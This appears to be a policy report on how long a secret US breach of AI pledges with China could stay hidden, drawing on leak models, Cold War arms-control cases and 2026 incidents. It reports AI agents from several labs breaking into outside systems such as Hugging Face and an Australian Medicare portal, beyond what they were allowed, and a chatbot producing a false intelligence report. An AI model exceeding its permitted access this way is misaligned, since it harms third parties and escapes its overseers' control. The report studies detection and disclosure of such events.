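The 44 percent for 30,000 people is mostly an input to the calculation, not a prediction. Grimes set p so that a secret of that size would have an even chance of coming out within six years, so the chance within five has to be a little lower. The 44 percent for 500 people at the higher rate likewise repeats the FBI case.

All three of Grimes's cases were secrets that came out. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) argues that nobody can work out how often secrets come out by looking only at those that did, because nobody can count the ones that were kept. If American officials have hidden dozens of programs as large as PRISM for decades, the true p is far below Grimes's estimate. Grimes raised this problem himself but thought his other assumptions were cautious enough to outweigh it.

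Some of those assumptions instead make leaks look less likely. Most of the NSA's 30,000 employees probably knew nothing about PRISM. If only 300 knew about it, p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 500 people would have about a 60 percent chance of coming out within five years instead of 1 percent. Hagen also objects to the head counts, because an institution's size is a poor guide to how many of its staff could learn a particular secret. He adds that the three cases have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published in medical journals, so anyone who read the right articles could have known about the study.

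The formula also treats leaks as independent events, an assumption that Grimes (2021) states outright in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. It assumes that one person's decision to talk has no effect on anyone else's, and that the risk is the same in the first year as in the tenth. But insiders respond to the same pressures at the same time. A prosecution can frighten an entire agency, and OpenAI's exit terms discouraged a whole group of former employees from criticising the company until one journalist's report led it to release most of them from those terms.

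When people's choices about whether to talk are linked like this, secrets last longer on average than the formula implies. Suppose that half of all programs have staff who never talk, and the other half have staff who are twice as likely to talk as Grimes assumed. The average p is unchanged. But for programs of 30,000 people over five years, the chance of exposure falls from 44 percent to about 33 percent. Doubling the staff's likelihood of talking less than doubles the chance of exposure, because some of those secrets would have come out anyway.

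Grimes assumes that a single leak is enough to end a conspiracy, but the history of NSA surveillance makes this doubtful. Hagen recounts that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, alleged in 2006 that the company was giving the agency access to vast amounts of data. The press and Congress took an interest, but little changed. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information. Drake went to Congress first and then to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. Snowden succeeded where they had failed because he brought documents. If someone like Klein alleged that the United States was breaking an AI pledge, Chinese officials might take the claim more seriously than the American public took his, since they already suspect Washington, but they couldn't prove it.

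### Three secrets and how long they lasted

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. The US Army set it up in August 1942, and the American public learned its purpose three years later, when Harry Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. If all 130,000 had known the purpose, Grimes's formula with the low p would put the chance of exposure within three years at about 71 percent. But most didn't know what they were making. If 5,000 did, the chance would be about 6 percent. Nobody has an exact count of those who knew, so the case fits almost any view of how well people keep secrets.

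Congress didn't expose the Manhattan Project. When a Senate committee led by Harry Truman began asking about a huge plant in Washington State, the secretary of war asked him to drop the inquiry, and he did. Truman learned the details only after he became president.

Yet the main rival government knew. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, passed information to Soviet intelligence for years. In July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force, and Stalin showed little interest, probably because he already knew. Grimes designed his formula to describe exposure to the public, and it leaves out spying by outsiders. If the United States secretly broke a pledge to China, Beijing may also be more likely to learn of it from a spy than from a newspaper, and it might keep as quiet as Moscow did.

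The F-117, a fighter-sized attack aircraft that is hard to see on radar, stayed officially secret for longer. In November 1978 the Air Force chose Lockheed to build it. It first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983. The Pentagon acknowledged it in November 1988, ten years after the project began and five years after it entered service. Several thousand people at Lockheed and at a remote base in Nevada probably worked on or around it. For 5,000 people over ten years, the low p gives an 18 percent chance of exposure.

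Whether the secret lasted ten years depends on what counts as exposure. Reporters were writing about a stealth fighter well before 1988. In 1986 a toy company sold a model of it, with the wrong name (the F-19) and the wrong shape. One of the aircraft crashed in California that summer, and the Air Force sealed off the site and would not identify the plane. So years before the announcement, attentive outsiders, including Soviet analysts, knew roughly what the United States had, but they couldn't have described it accurately. If a pledge had banned such aircraft, the reports would have given Moscow good grounds for suspicion but not for a formal accusation.

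PRISM began in 2007 and stayed secret for about six years, until Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents about it to journalists in June 2013. It resembles a possible AI breach more closely than the two aircraft and weapons projects do, because it depended on private technology companies. By 2013 the NSA was obtaining data from nine of them, including Microsoft and Google, under secret legal orders. Yahoo challenged earlier demands in a secret court in 2008 and lost, but the public didn't learn that Yahoo was the company until after Snowden's disclosures. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon in public in 2026 because the dispute was over a contract it was free to refuse. If the government used compulsory orders, a company might have to object in secret.

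Snowden's documents gave foreign governments, including China's, a detailed account of American methods. But a six-year delay is four times as long as the longest lead Trump claims the United States has over China in AI.

### The accidents of 2026

Most of the evidence on how quickly AI labs' own secrets come out comes from accidents. In 2026 several labs admitted that AI agents had got into other organisations' computers during tests or research tasks. No government was hiding a broken pledge in any of these cases, but they show who first noticed an event that a lab would have preferred not to happen, and the *disclosure lag*, which is the time between an event and the day outsiders learn of it.

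The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had the shortest delay before disclosure. The intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in, but it didn't know whose (Help Net Security, *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent*, 2026). The FBI heard of the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agent was responsible, according to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. OpenAI began to suspect its agent only after reading Hugging Face's post, and found evidence in its logs on 18 and 19 July (Moon, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, 2026). The two companies first spoke around 20 July, and OpenAI went public the next day.

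The warning signs took longer to emerge. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed signals weeks before the attack. The public learned of them from OpenAI's own technical report of 26 August. In September an independent researcher in Germany, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed that event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity seemed to go beyond the company's account. The Straits Times article that carried the Reuters report, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, also describes a case involving RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees learned of their AI's role there only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety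 group, had found it.

The Australian case is the best documented, because the government had to give parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses the documents to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal, using an address for tips from the public. Nobody opened the email until the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

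For up to 54 of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email, OpenAI apparently didn't know what had happened. For at least 29 days it knew and didn't tell Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and conceded that this "was not good enough". The delay in finding the intrusion is the bigger problem for a pledge to report AI incidents, like the one Washington and Beijing are discussing, because a government can't report an incident that the lab responsible hasn't found.

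Australian officials were also reluctant to publicize the breach. The agency's security chief planned to seek OpenAI's agreement that neither side would publish anything about it without the other's consent, and an internal briefing called its impact low. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. He complained about OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also cover why government systems had failed to notice the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

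Google's incident came out through the press. During a test in May by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular told Google at the end of July, and that Google disclosed nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal called in September. But in The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, Google says it detected the incidents itself in July. Google had told the three companies and the federal authorities, but said it saw no need for a public announcement because the model had stopped each time and done no harm. Google was among the last of the big labs to admit such a lapse (Sabin 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing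 mishap*).

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The tester Irregular was involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular says it notified the relevant labs in late July. Irregular may therefore have found some of Anthropic's cases before Anthropic did, though the timing alone doesn't establish that.

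| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the public learned | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim | 16 July for the attack; 21 July for OpenAI's role | 5 days; 10 days |
| Earlier probing of Hugging Face | From 13 May | OpenAI for part of it; an outside researcher for the rest | 26 August in part; September for the rest | 15 weeks; about 4 months |
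| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 23 September (government told on 10 September) | 96 days (83 to the government) |
| Google's test | May | Irregular or Google, in July | About 18 September, after a newspaper called | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | 30 July, from Anthropic | 3 to 4 months |

Most of these lags are a few months, much shorter than Trump's year or more. That might be soon enough to complain about a broken pledge on cross-border harm, but it is far too slow for an emergency.

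Most of the cases came out because of outsiders. Hugging Face saw an intruder on its own servers. An independent researcher and a safety group found traces that OpenAI had missed or not fully described, and a newspaper forced Google to disclose its case. None of them needed a source inside a lab, because the agents had left the lab and affected other people's property.

Medicare looks like an exception. Kwon agreed with the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email, Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. Victims with weak monitoring may never notice a breach, so even a pledge about cross-border harm can't rely entirely on them to detect violations. But OpenAI was searching its old records, most likely because Hugging Face had caught OpenAI's agents in July, so that discovery probably led to many of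 the others. By the time of the inquiry, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day on the search.

If a lab secretly trained a model past an agreed limit, no victim would have server logs to reveal it. The model would run on the lab's own computers or a contractor's, and no researcher in Germany could find its traces. Outsiders would also lack evidence if software on a classified network began making decisions reserved for people, because a bomb crater doesn't show who approved the target. In both cases, only insiders could start the kind of discovery that exposed OpenAI's agents.

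### Secrets that stay inside a lab

OpenAI kept a security breach from the public for more than a year. In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum where employees discussed the company's technology. Executives told the staff and the board that April but did not tell the FBI. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, citing two people familiar with it. Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024), reports that executives saw no threat to national security because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and they believed he had no link to a foreign government. Some employees worried that China or another state might try to steal the company's technology.

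The OpenAI hack is closer to a hidden breach of a pledge than any of the agent incidents, because it had no outside victim and several hundred people knew about it. It stayed secret for about fifteen months, roughly as long as The Intercept waited for the Pentagon's AI contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee who criticised OpenAI's security after the hack, later lost his job. The company accused him of leaking internal information and denied that his criticism was the reason, but he disputed its account (SweClockers, *Open AI hackat*).

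If 500 people knew, Grimes's method gives a p of about 1.6 in a thousand for this case, roughly 400 times his low value. At that rate, a secret shared by 500 people would have a 56 percent chance of coming out within eighteen months. Like his calculation, this one is flawed because it starts from a secret that came out. But it suggests that AI researchers may leak far more readily than NSA staff, who have clearances and can go to prison for leaking.

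Other leaks from the labs also make it hard to argue that a lab could hide the mere existence of a much stronger model from everyone for years. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week anyone could download them. In November 2023 Reuters reported that a project called Q* had alarmed some OpenAI researchers. In July 2024 Reuters described a related project, code-named Strawberry, two months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. After the Hugging Face attack, Reuters needed only a few days to find insiders who would say how long the agent had been loose and that OpenAI had noticed late, neither of which was in the company's announcement. OpenAI complained of "several inaccuracies" but didn't name them. In November 2026 more than two dozen people spoke anonymously about unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

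Leaks about products are less reliable on the details that would matter for a pledge. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it in March 2023. Rumours circulated during those seven months, including a popular one that the model had 100 trillion parameters, which Sam Altman publicly dismissed. An outsider could be confident that a new model was coming and still have no idea how large it was. A limit on training would probably depend on a number like that, so Beijing would have to decide which rumour to believe.

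People also have more reasons to talk about products than about classified work. Investors, customers and rival labs want to know what is coming, so reporters cover it constantly, and a researcher who tells a friend about a new model risks a job rather than prosecution. The strongest evidence that classified AI leaks too is probably the news of Claude's use in the Venezuela operation, which came out within weeks although the military work was secret. But Anthropic and the Pentagon were then fighting over how the military could use the model, and both cared how the public saw the dispute. If a company and the government had agreed to break a pledge together, neither would have that reason to talk, and a leak would have to come from someone lower down willing to take the risk alone.

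## Secret American programs under earlier arms-control commitments

The United States has been making arms-control commitments for much longer than AI pledges, so investigators have had decades to look for secret violations. They found that the CIA kept a small stock of poison that a president had promised to destroy, and later built part of a germ bomb that some American officials thought a treaty banned. The Energy Department hid about a fifth of the country's nuclear tests, though no treaty required it to announce them. Nobody has found an American violation on the scale of the biological weapons program that the Soviet Union ran for about twenty years in violation of a treaty.

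### The CIA's shellfish toxin

On 25 November 1969, Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. In February 1970 he extended the promise to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. No treaty required this yet. Nixon had made a public promise and ordered his own agencies to carry it out, so the case resembles today's AI pledges more than any treaty does.

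The Army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, held a stock of germs and toxins for the CIA, and its staff destroyed nearly all of it in 1970. But a CIA branch chief had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin moved to a vault in an agency building. He saw no sense in destroying the toxin because it had been so hard to obtain. A Senate history page, *Church Committee Created*, says this was enough to kill thousands of people.

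The Church Committee's *Unauthorized Storage of Toxic Agents* (1976) records the testimony of the people involved, who were questioned by senators. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for the agency's work at Fort Detrick. The two middle-ranking officers who kept the toxin said they had told nobody, including their immediate superior. Richard Helms, the CIA director in 1970, testified that he had ordered the whole stock destroyed, but he gave the order orally, as he often did with sensitive matters. Nathan Gordon, a CIA chemist, testified that he never received such an order. A Pentagon official told the committee that the Pentagon's inventory didn't list the toxin either. In January 1973, a National Security Council committee told Nixon that the programs for disposing of the stocks were "virtually complete".

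The toxin stayed hidden for more than five years. William Colby, a later CIA director, asked staff in 1973 to report questionable past activities, but they did not find the toxin. He repeated the instruction, and in April 1975 a tip from inside the agency about the Fort Detrick work led to a new search. The searchers opened the vault on 20 May. The CIA told the White House and the chairmen of its oversight committees at once, and Church's committee in mid-June. Church held public hearings that September and displayed a CIA dart gun. It is hard to imagine the Soviet government doing the same. But Congress was investigating the CIA that year mainly because of other scandals, including plots to assassinate foreign leaders, and without them the toxin might have stayed in the vault much longer.

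The officers clearly disobeyed the president, but it is less clear whether they also put the United States in breach of a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, opened for signature in 1972 but bound the United States only from March 1975. Parties then had until the end of that year to destroy what they held. Church said that the United States had been under a "solemn international commitment" for the whole five years, but James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, corrected the dates. The CIA had held the toxin for only eight weeks under a binding treaty, and the deadline for destroying it was still months away. Leonard also said that keeping such a stock in reserve for some other use would not have been legitimate under the convention.

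He expected other governments to remain willing to make agreements with the United States after the discovery, because the evasion had not come from the top, but he also expected them to become more demanding. American diplomats had been able to resist detailed enforcement rules by saying that everyone knew the United States would comply, and that argument would now be less convincing.

Leonard also admitted that the United States had joined the convention knowing that it could not check what other countries were doing. He added that, as the toxin showed, "we could not know about our own situation". A president could likewise promise Beijing in good faith that humans will make certain military decisions, and be wrong. Leonard proposed sending an unclassified written order to the people who do the work and having each office certify in writing that it complies. He had heard that the Army did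 something similar for the treaty limiting missile defences. Doing this for an AI pledge would take little effort and make it harder for an official to claim that no order had reached him, but other countries would still have to rely on the American government's own account of its compliance.

### Three biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001, the New York Times revealed three secret American projects that tested the limits of the Biological Weapons Convention. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001) explained that the convention allows work with germs for protective and other peaceful purposes, but does not define defensive research or provide any way to catch cheaters.

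The CIA's project, Clear Vision, began in 1997. The agency feared that someone was selling a small Soviet-designed germ bomb abroad. When its spies failed to obtain one, it built a model without a fuse and other essential parts, and a contractor tested it with harmless substitutes for germs. At about the same time, the Pentagon ran Project Bacchus, in which experts assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. They also used harmless substitutes. The third was part of Project Jefferson, a Pentagon intelligence program. Russian scientists had reported making a modified anthrax strain that resisted their own vaccine, and the Pentagon planned to recreate it to find out whether the American vaccine still worked. The newspaper revealed this plan before it was carried out, and officials expected final approval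 later that month.

Officials told the reporters that Bill Clinton, who took a strong interest in germ weapons, was never briefed on any of the projects. The Pentagon did not report its factory to the White House. White House staff learned of Clear Vision after it was under way, and some worried that the benefits didn't justify the risks. The CIA said it had briefed the National Security Council's staff and the relevant congressional committees. If so, some overseers knew about Clear Vision while it remained secret from the public for about four years.

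The government argued that purpose decides what the convention permits. It said that designing a vaccine or detector against a weapon requires understanding the weapon, and that the model bomb could not have hurt anyone. CIA lawyers approved Clear Vision on those grounds, and a review by several departments, led by a White House lawyer, agreed. After the story broke, Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke argued, in a briefing reproduced in FAS's *September 2001 News* (2001), that the convention allows purely defensive work and small quantities of an agent for study. The State Department's transcript, International Information Programs' *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says* (2001), records her claim that the United States had complied "in all instances".

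Some American officials had disagreed in private. After the bomb tests ended in 2000, departments debated Clear Vision again without resolving the dispute. A State Department official argued that the ban on developing or acquiring weapons covered even a partial model, whatever the reason for building it. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," said another. The Soviet Union and Iraq had also described their programs as defensive, so a rule that depends on purpose is hard for outsiders to check. Officials told the Times that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run all three projects at once.

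Critics also objected that the United States had left these projects out of its annual declarations. Since 1991 the members of the convention had promised to describe their biodefence programs to each other every year, though that promise is political and not legally binding. Leonard told the reporters, 26 years after his Senate testimony, that the research was "foolish, but not illegal". He thought some work of this kind could be justified, but only if it was done openly, because other countries assume the worst about any secret program that is exposed.

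His judgment on the law seems reasonable for Bacchus, which used ordinary equipment and no dangerous germs. Clear Vision is harder to defend. The convention bans weapons "designed to use" germs for hostile purposes. The model's designers wanted to measure a threat, but they did so by copying a device whose only function was to spread germs.

The projects also made the United States less willing to accept inspections. In the summer of 2001, George W. Bush's administration rejected a draft agreement to strengthen the convention. It would have required countries to disclose certain defensive research sites and open them to international inspection. Miller and colleagues reported that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for the rejection. Many security officials in both administrations believed that the disclosures would show adversaries where the country was most vulnerable.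 A pledge on military AI would probably meet the same objection, since the agencies that now test commercial models in secret could sincerely say that an inspector would learn too much.

Officials told reporters about the research, and the government apparently gave some help with the story, since a questioner at Clarke's briefing said that the Times and ABC News had toured the Nevada site. The White House confirmed the research the day the story came out (RFE/RL, 2001). Foreign governments said little despite concerns about compliance, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, an article in an arms-control magazine. The attacks of 11 September, a week after the story, probably drew attention away from it.

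### 204 unannounced nuclear tests

In December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary disclosed 204 secret American nuclear tests, about a fifth of all American tests. They took place underground between 1963 and 1990, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993). In *Openness*, the speech announcing the disclosure, O'Leary (1993) said her department had kept them secret to stop the Russians from monitoring them.

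The secret nuclear tests broke no known commitment. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but allowed them underground. A later treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither treaty required governments to announce every test. But the 1963 treaty also banned underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders, and 36 of the secret tests accidentally released radioactive particles into the air. If any of it had drifted abroad, the secrecy would have helped to hide a violation.

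The public knew that secret tests took place. The Department of Energy had stated in an earlier public list that it had not announced some of the underground tests since 1963 and that information about them was classified. Outsiders did not know how many there were, but they could find some of them because underground explosions send waves through the earth that distant instruments can record. In January 1988 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published evidence of 71 secret tests, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Seismic Study Finds Secret Nuclear Tests*. By the time of O'Leary's speech, civilians with no access to classified information had found 111 of the 204 secret tests, or 54 percent, mainly because Riley Geary of the California Institute of Technology had combed through the seismic records. The count of 111 comes from Norris and Cochran (1994), *United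 States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992*, a working paper for the same group.

The Soviet seismic station at Borovoye, in northern Kazakhstan, was unusually good at detecting explosions in Nevada, 10,000 kilometres away. Adushkin and An (1993), in *Teleseismic Monitoring of Underground Nuclear Explosions at the Nevada Test Site*, reported that it recorded 414 of 652 American underground tests between 1961 and 1991. It missed some because they were too small and others because of equipment trouble. It could detect Nevada explosions as small as 2 to 5 kilotons, and with other information about the rock, seismologists could use its readings to estimate a test's size to within about 20 percent.

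The station's 63 percent does not measure how well it detected secret tests, because the Soviet list of 652 tests probably left out many that were still secret. Norris and Cochran counted 836 American underground tests over a slightly longer period. The secret tests that civilians found were small, and Borovoye presumably missed a larger share of small tests. But it was only one station in a network, and Soviet stations certainly recorded some of the unannounced tests. *On registration previously unannounced underground nuclear tests USA by seismic stations* (Adushkin and An, 1996), which the same two scientists published three years after the disclosure, is about those recordings.

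The Soviet government also used its findings to argue for a complete test ban. At a press conference in August 1986, Colonel Vitaly Koutashansky of the Soviet defence ministry said that his country had detected three small unannounced American tests in the previous year, besides the 15 that Washington had announced. He argued that this proved the two countries could verify a ban. The Los Angeles Times' *3 U.S. A-Tests Detected, Easing Verification Issue, Soviets Say* reported that the Energy Department confirmed the 15 and would not confirm the three. Moscow had a motive to exaggerate, because it was pressing the United States to join its own pause in testing. Even so, Soviet officials clearly knew things about American testing that the American government refused to tell its own citizens for another seven years.

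Secret American nuclear tests were detected because an explosion in Nevada shakes the ground in Kazakhstan, and American openness had little to do with it. Training an AI model sends no comparable signal abroad. Thomas Cochran drew the hopeful lesson from the 1988 study that it is hard to hide a "militarily significant" testing program. That was probably true of bombs, because distant stations record larger explosions more easily. The amount of computing behind an AI model does not show what the model can do, or whether an army is using it.

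### The public fight over the missile-defence treaty

The best evidence that American conduct in arms control is visible is a dispute over the meaning of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles and barred both countries from developing or testing such defences in space. Ronald Reagan wanted a space-based defence, and in October 1985 his administration announced a new interpretation that allowed development and testing of systems based on new technologies such as lasers.

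Allied governments and members of Congress objected. Within days the administration said it would follow the traditional reading in practice, but maintained that the new one was legally correct. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the classified record of the negotiations and told the Senate in March 1987 that the new reading was wrong. Congress then funded only tests that fit the traditional reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

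The Soviet Union could follow this fight in the newspapers and learn which tests the administration had in mind, what the lawyers argued, and that Congress had blocked the money. Beijing knows much less about how the Pentagon interprets "involved" in the Shenzhen understanding.

The dispute over Clear Vision, like the one over Reagan's missile defence, arose because government lawyers found that a treaty allowed something its plain wording seemed to rule out, and other officials thought they were wrong. Missile defence was a huge program that needed Congress to fund its tests openly, and Reagan had promoted it on television. The CIA's model bomb was small and secret, so the State Department's objection stayed inside the government until reporters heard of it. A classified legal opinion on an AI pledge would probably stay inside the government too, and senators could not argue against it on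 the Senate floor unless somebody made it public.

### Leaving openly or breaking secretly

American presidents who wanted to leave a treaty have usually said so publicly. In December 2001 George W. Bush gave Russia the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required, and the United States left in June 2002. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States publicly accused Russia from 2014 of testing a banned missile, gave notice in February 2019 and left that August. Sixteen days later it tested a ground-launched missile that the treaty would have forbidden. The test was not much of a surprise, because the Pentagon had announced in 2017 that it was doing research, which the treaty allowed, on such a missile. The Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed observation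 aircraft over each other's territory. The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave, and it left in November.

These exits may have done damage, but they were open, and a president who can leave with six months' notice has less reason to cheat. R Street Institute attributes both open withdrawal and secret defection to weak verification and the mild consequences of breaking an agreement. The motives differ, though. A government that leaves openly frees its rival to build the same weapons, whereas one that cheats gains only if its rival keeps obeying the agreement. This helps to explain why Washington had little temptation to cheat on germ weapons, since Nixon's defence secretary had himself recommended giving them up and Leonard testified that the country was safer without them. An agreed limit on AI capability would create a stronger temptation, because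 a secret lead over China would be worth most while China kept to the limit.

The government's announced withdrawals also do not show that it never secretly broke a commitment. The current AI pledges have no withdrawal clause, so a president who stopped honouring the Shenzhen understanding would not have to notify anyone. He could let it lapse without deciding whether he had left it or broken it.

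### The Soviet program

The R Street Institute's example of secret defection is the Soviet germ-weapons program, for which the government built entire cities and employed tens of thousands of people, according to Miller and colleagues. In 1979 an outbreak of anthrax near a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the program. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the program in 1992.

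| Case | Commitment | What was hidden | For how long | How it came out | Breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA toxin | Nixon's promise of 1969–70; the convention from March 1975 | About 11 grams in one vault | 5 years | A search inside the CIA, then Senate hearings | Of Nixon's promise, yes; the treaty's deadline had not passed |
| Clear Vision | Biological Weapons Convention | An incomplete model bomb | About 4 years | Officials who spoke to reporters | Disputed |
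| Bacchus | Biological Weapons Convention | A small plant using harmless substitutes | At least 8 months after it ended | Officials who spoke to reporters | Probably not |
| Jefferson's anthrax plan | Biological Weapons Convention | An experiment awaiting approval | Months | Officials who spoke to reporters | Disputed, and not yet carried out |
| Nuclear tests | No duty to announce | 204 underground explosions | 3 to 30 years | Seismic records, then the Energy Department | None known |
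| Soviet program | Biological Weapons Convention | A national weapons industry | About 20 years | Defectors, then Yeltsin | Yes |

The Soviet government itself organised a huge violation, while the clearest American breach was the work of a few officers who disobeyed a president. This difference supports part of what Dodge and Hochberg claim about the Cold War. But their stronger claim, that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating", is wrong, because Nixon's promise was broken for five years without his knowledge. That promise was also the only commitment in the table that rested on a president's public word alone, as the AI pledges do, though one case is too few to show that political promises are weaker than treaties.

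Hagen's objection to counting only exposed secrets applies here too. Still, a secret American weapons industry on the Soviet scale would have left behind workers, budgets and contaminated land, and fifty years of lawsuits and declassification would probably have exposed it. An AI breach could be much smaller. One lab could train a forbidden model with the staff and computers it already has, and a change of settings could let a targeting program proceed without human approval. Those breaches would be closer in size to the CIA's vault, which stayed secret for five years, than to a Soviet germ city.

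The precedents offer the least evidence about the case that would worry Beijing most, in which a president knowingly breaks a promise to a rival and orders officials to hide it. Nixon's subordinates ignored him, and Clinton's agencies relied on a disputed legal reading without telling him. Neither case shows how long a secret would last if the White House, the agency and the company all wanted to keep it.

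## Which AI pledges the United States could break unseen

Breaches of AI pledges would differ mostly in size, as the poison in the CIA's vault and the Soviet germ cities did. Some would take a few dozen people and leave nothing for outsiders to find, while others would need power stations. Three of the five pledges below already exist: human control of nuclear use, human involvement in major military actions, and notice of AI incidents. The other two are proposals to cap or pause large training runs and to limit how much AI research the labs hand over to AI.

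### Nuclear decisions

In November 2024 the White House wrote that Biden and Xi had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The plainest breach would be to let software order a launch without a human decision. The engineers who maintain the command software, the people who test it and the commanders who rely on it would have to know. They might number a hundred, all with clearances. Outsiders would see no missile movements or new construction. Members of Congress might hear of the change in a closed briefing, but Beijing would need a spy to learn of it.

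The Cold War record suggests that such a secret could last for years or decades. In the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower secretly authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him, and the first documents proving it became public in 1998. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service Perimeter, a system that could let a small crew in a bunker launch the remaining missiles if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the country's leaders. Western newspaper readers learned of it in 1993. Both governments hid how they would decide to launch, but neither arrangement broke a pledge, since people still made the final choice.

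Suppose an American president signed an order for software to carry out if sensors detected nuclear explosions on American soil and nobody in the chain of command answered. An American lawyer could say that a human had made the decision, perhaps years earlier, while a Chinese official could say that the software made it by determining that it was time to act. Even if they agreed on all the facts, they could disagree about whether the United States had kept its pledge.

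Washington has less reason to break this pledge than any of the others. Presidents and generals want to keep the decision for themselves, and a faulty automatic system would endanger Americans first. A secret system also wouldn't deter an enemy who didn't know about it. The United States could probably hide a breach for a very long time, but its lack of motive should give Beijing some comfort.

### Major military actions

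If software started a large military operation on its own, the target would know about it within minutes. But the command responsible could say that an officer had given the order, and the few dozen people in the operations centre who knew that the software had started it would all have security clearances, which bar them from disclosing classified information.

A breach is more likely to develop gradually, inside a campaign that a person did order. The Pentagon's figure for Iran, 13,000 targets in 38 days, works out at one target every four minutes around the clock. That allows four minutes per target if one officer at a time reviewed them, or two hours if thirty officers shared the work. A commander who cut the number of reviewers, or let the software proceed unless somebody objected in time, would leave evidence in the system's logs but change nothing that a satellite or a survivor could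 observe.

American officials talk quite freely about which AI models the military uses. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told journalists the move away from Anthropic's models was about 90 percent complete. Michael added that troops using Maven, the targeting system, preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok faster than either. Beijing can learn from these on-the-record remarks whose models help American officers choose targets, but not how much of the decision officers leave to the models.

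Even if all the facts were known, it might be unclear whether a breach had occurred. In spring 2026, during the Iran war, an American special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public sources and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst had AI format this as a standard intelligence report and sent it out, and commanders believed it. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. CNN revealed the episode that September, citing unnamed sources, and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* repeated its account.

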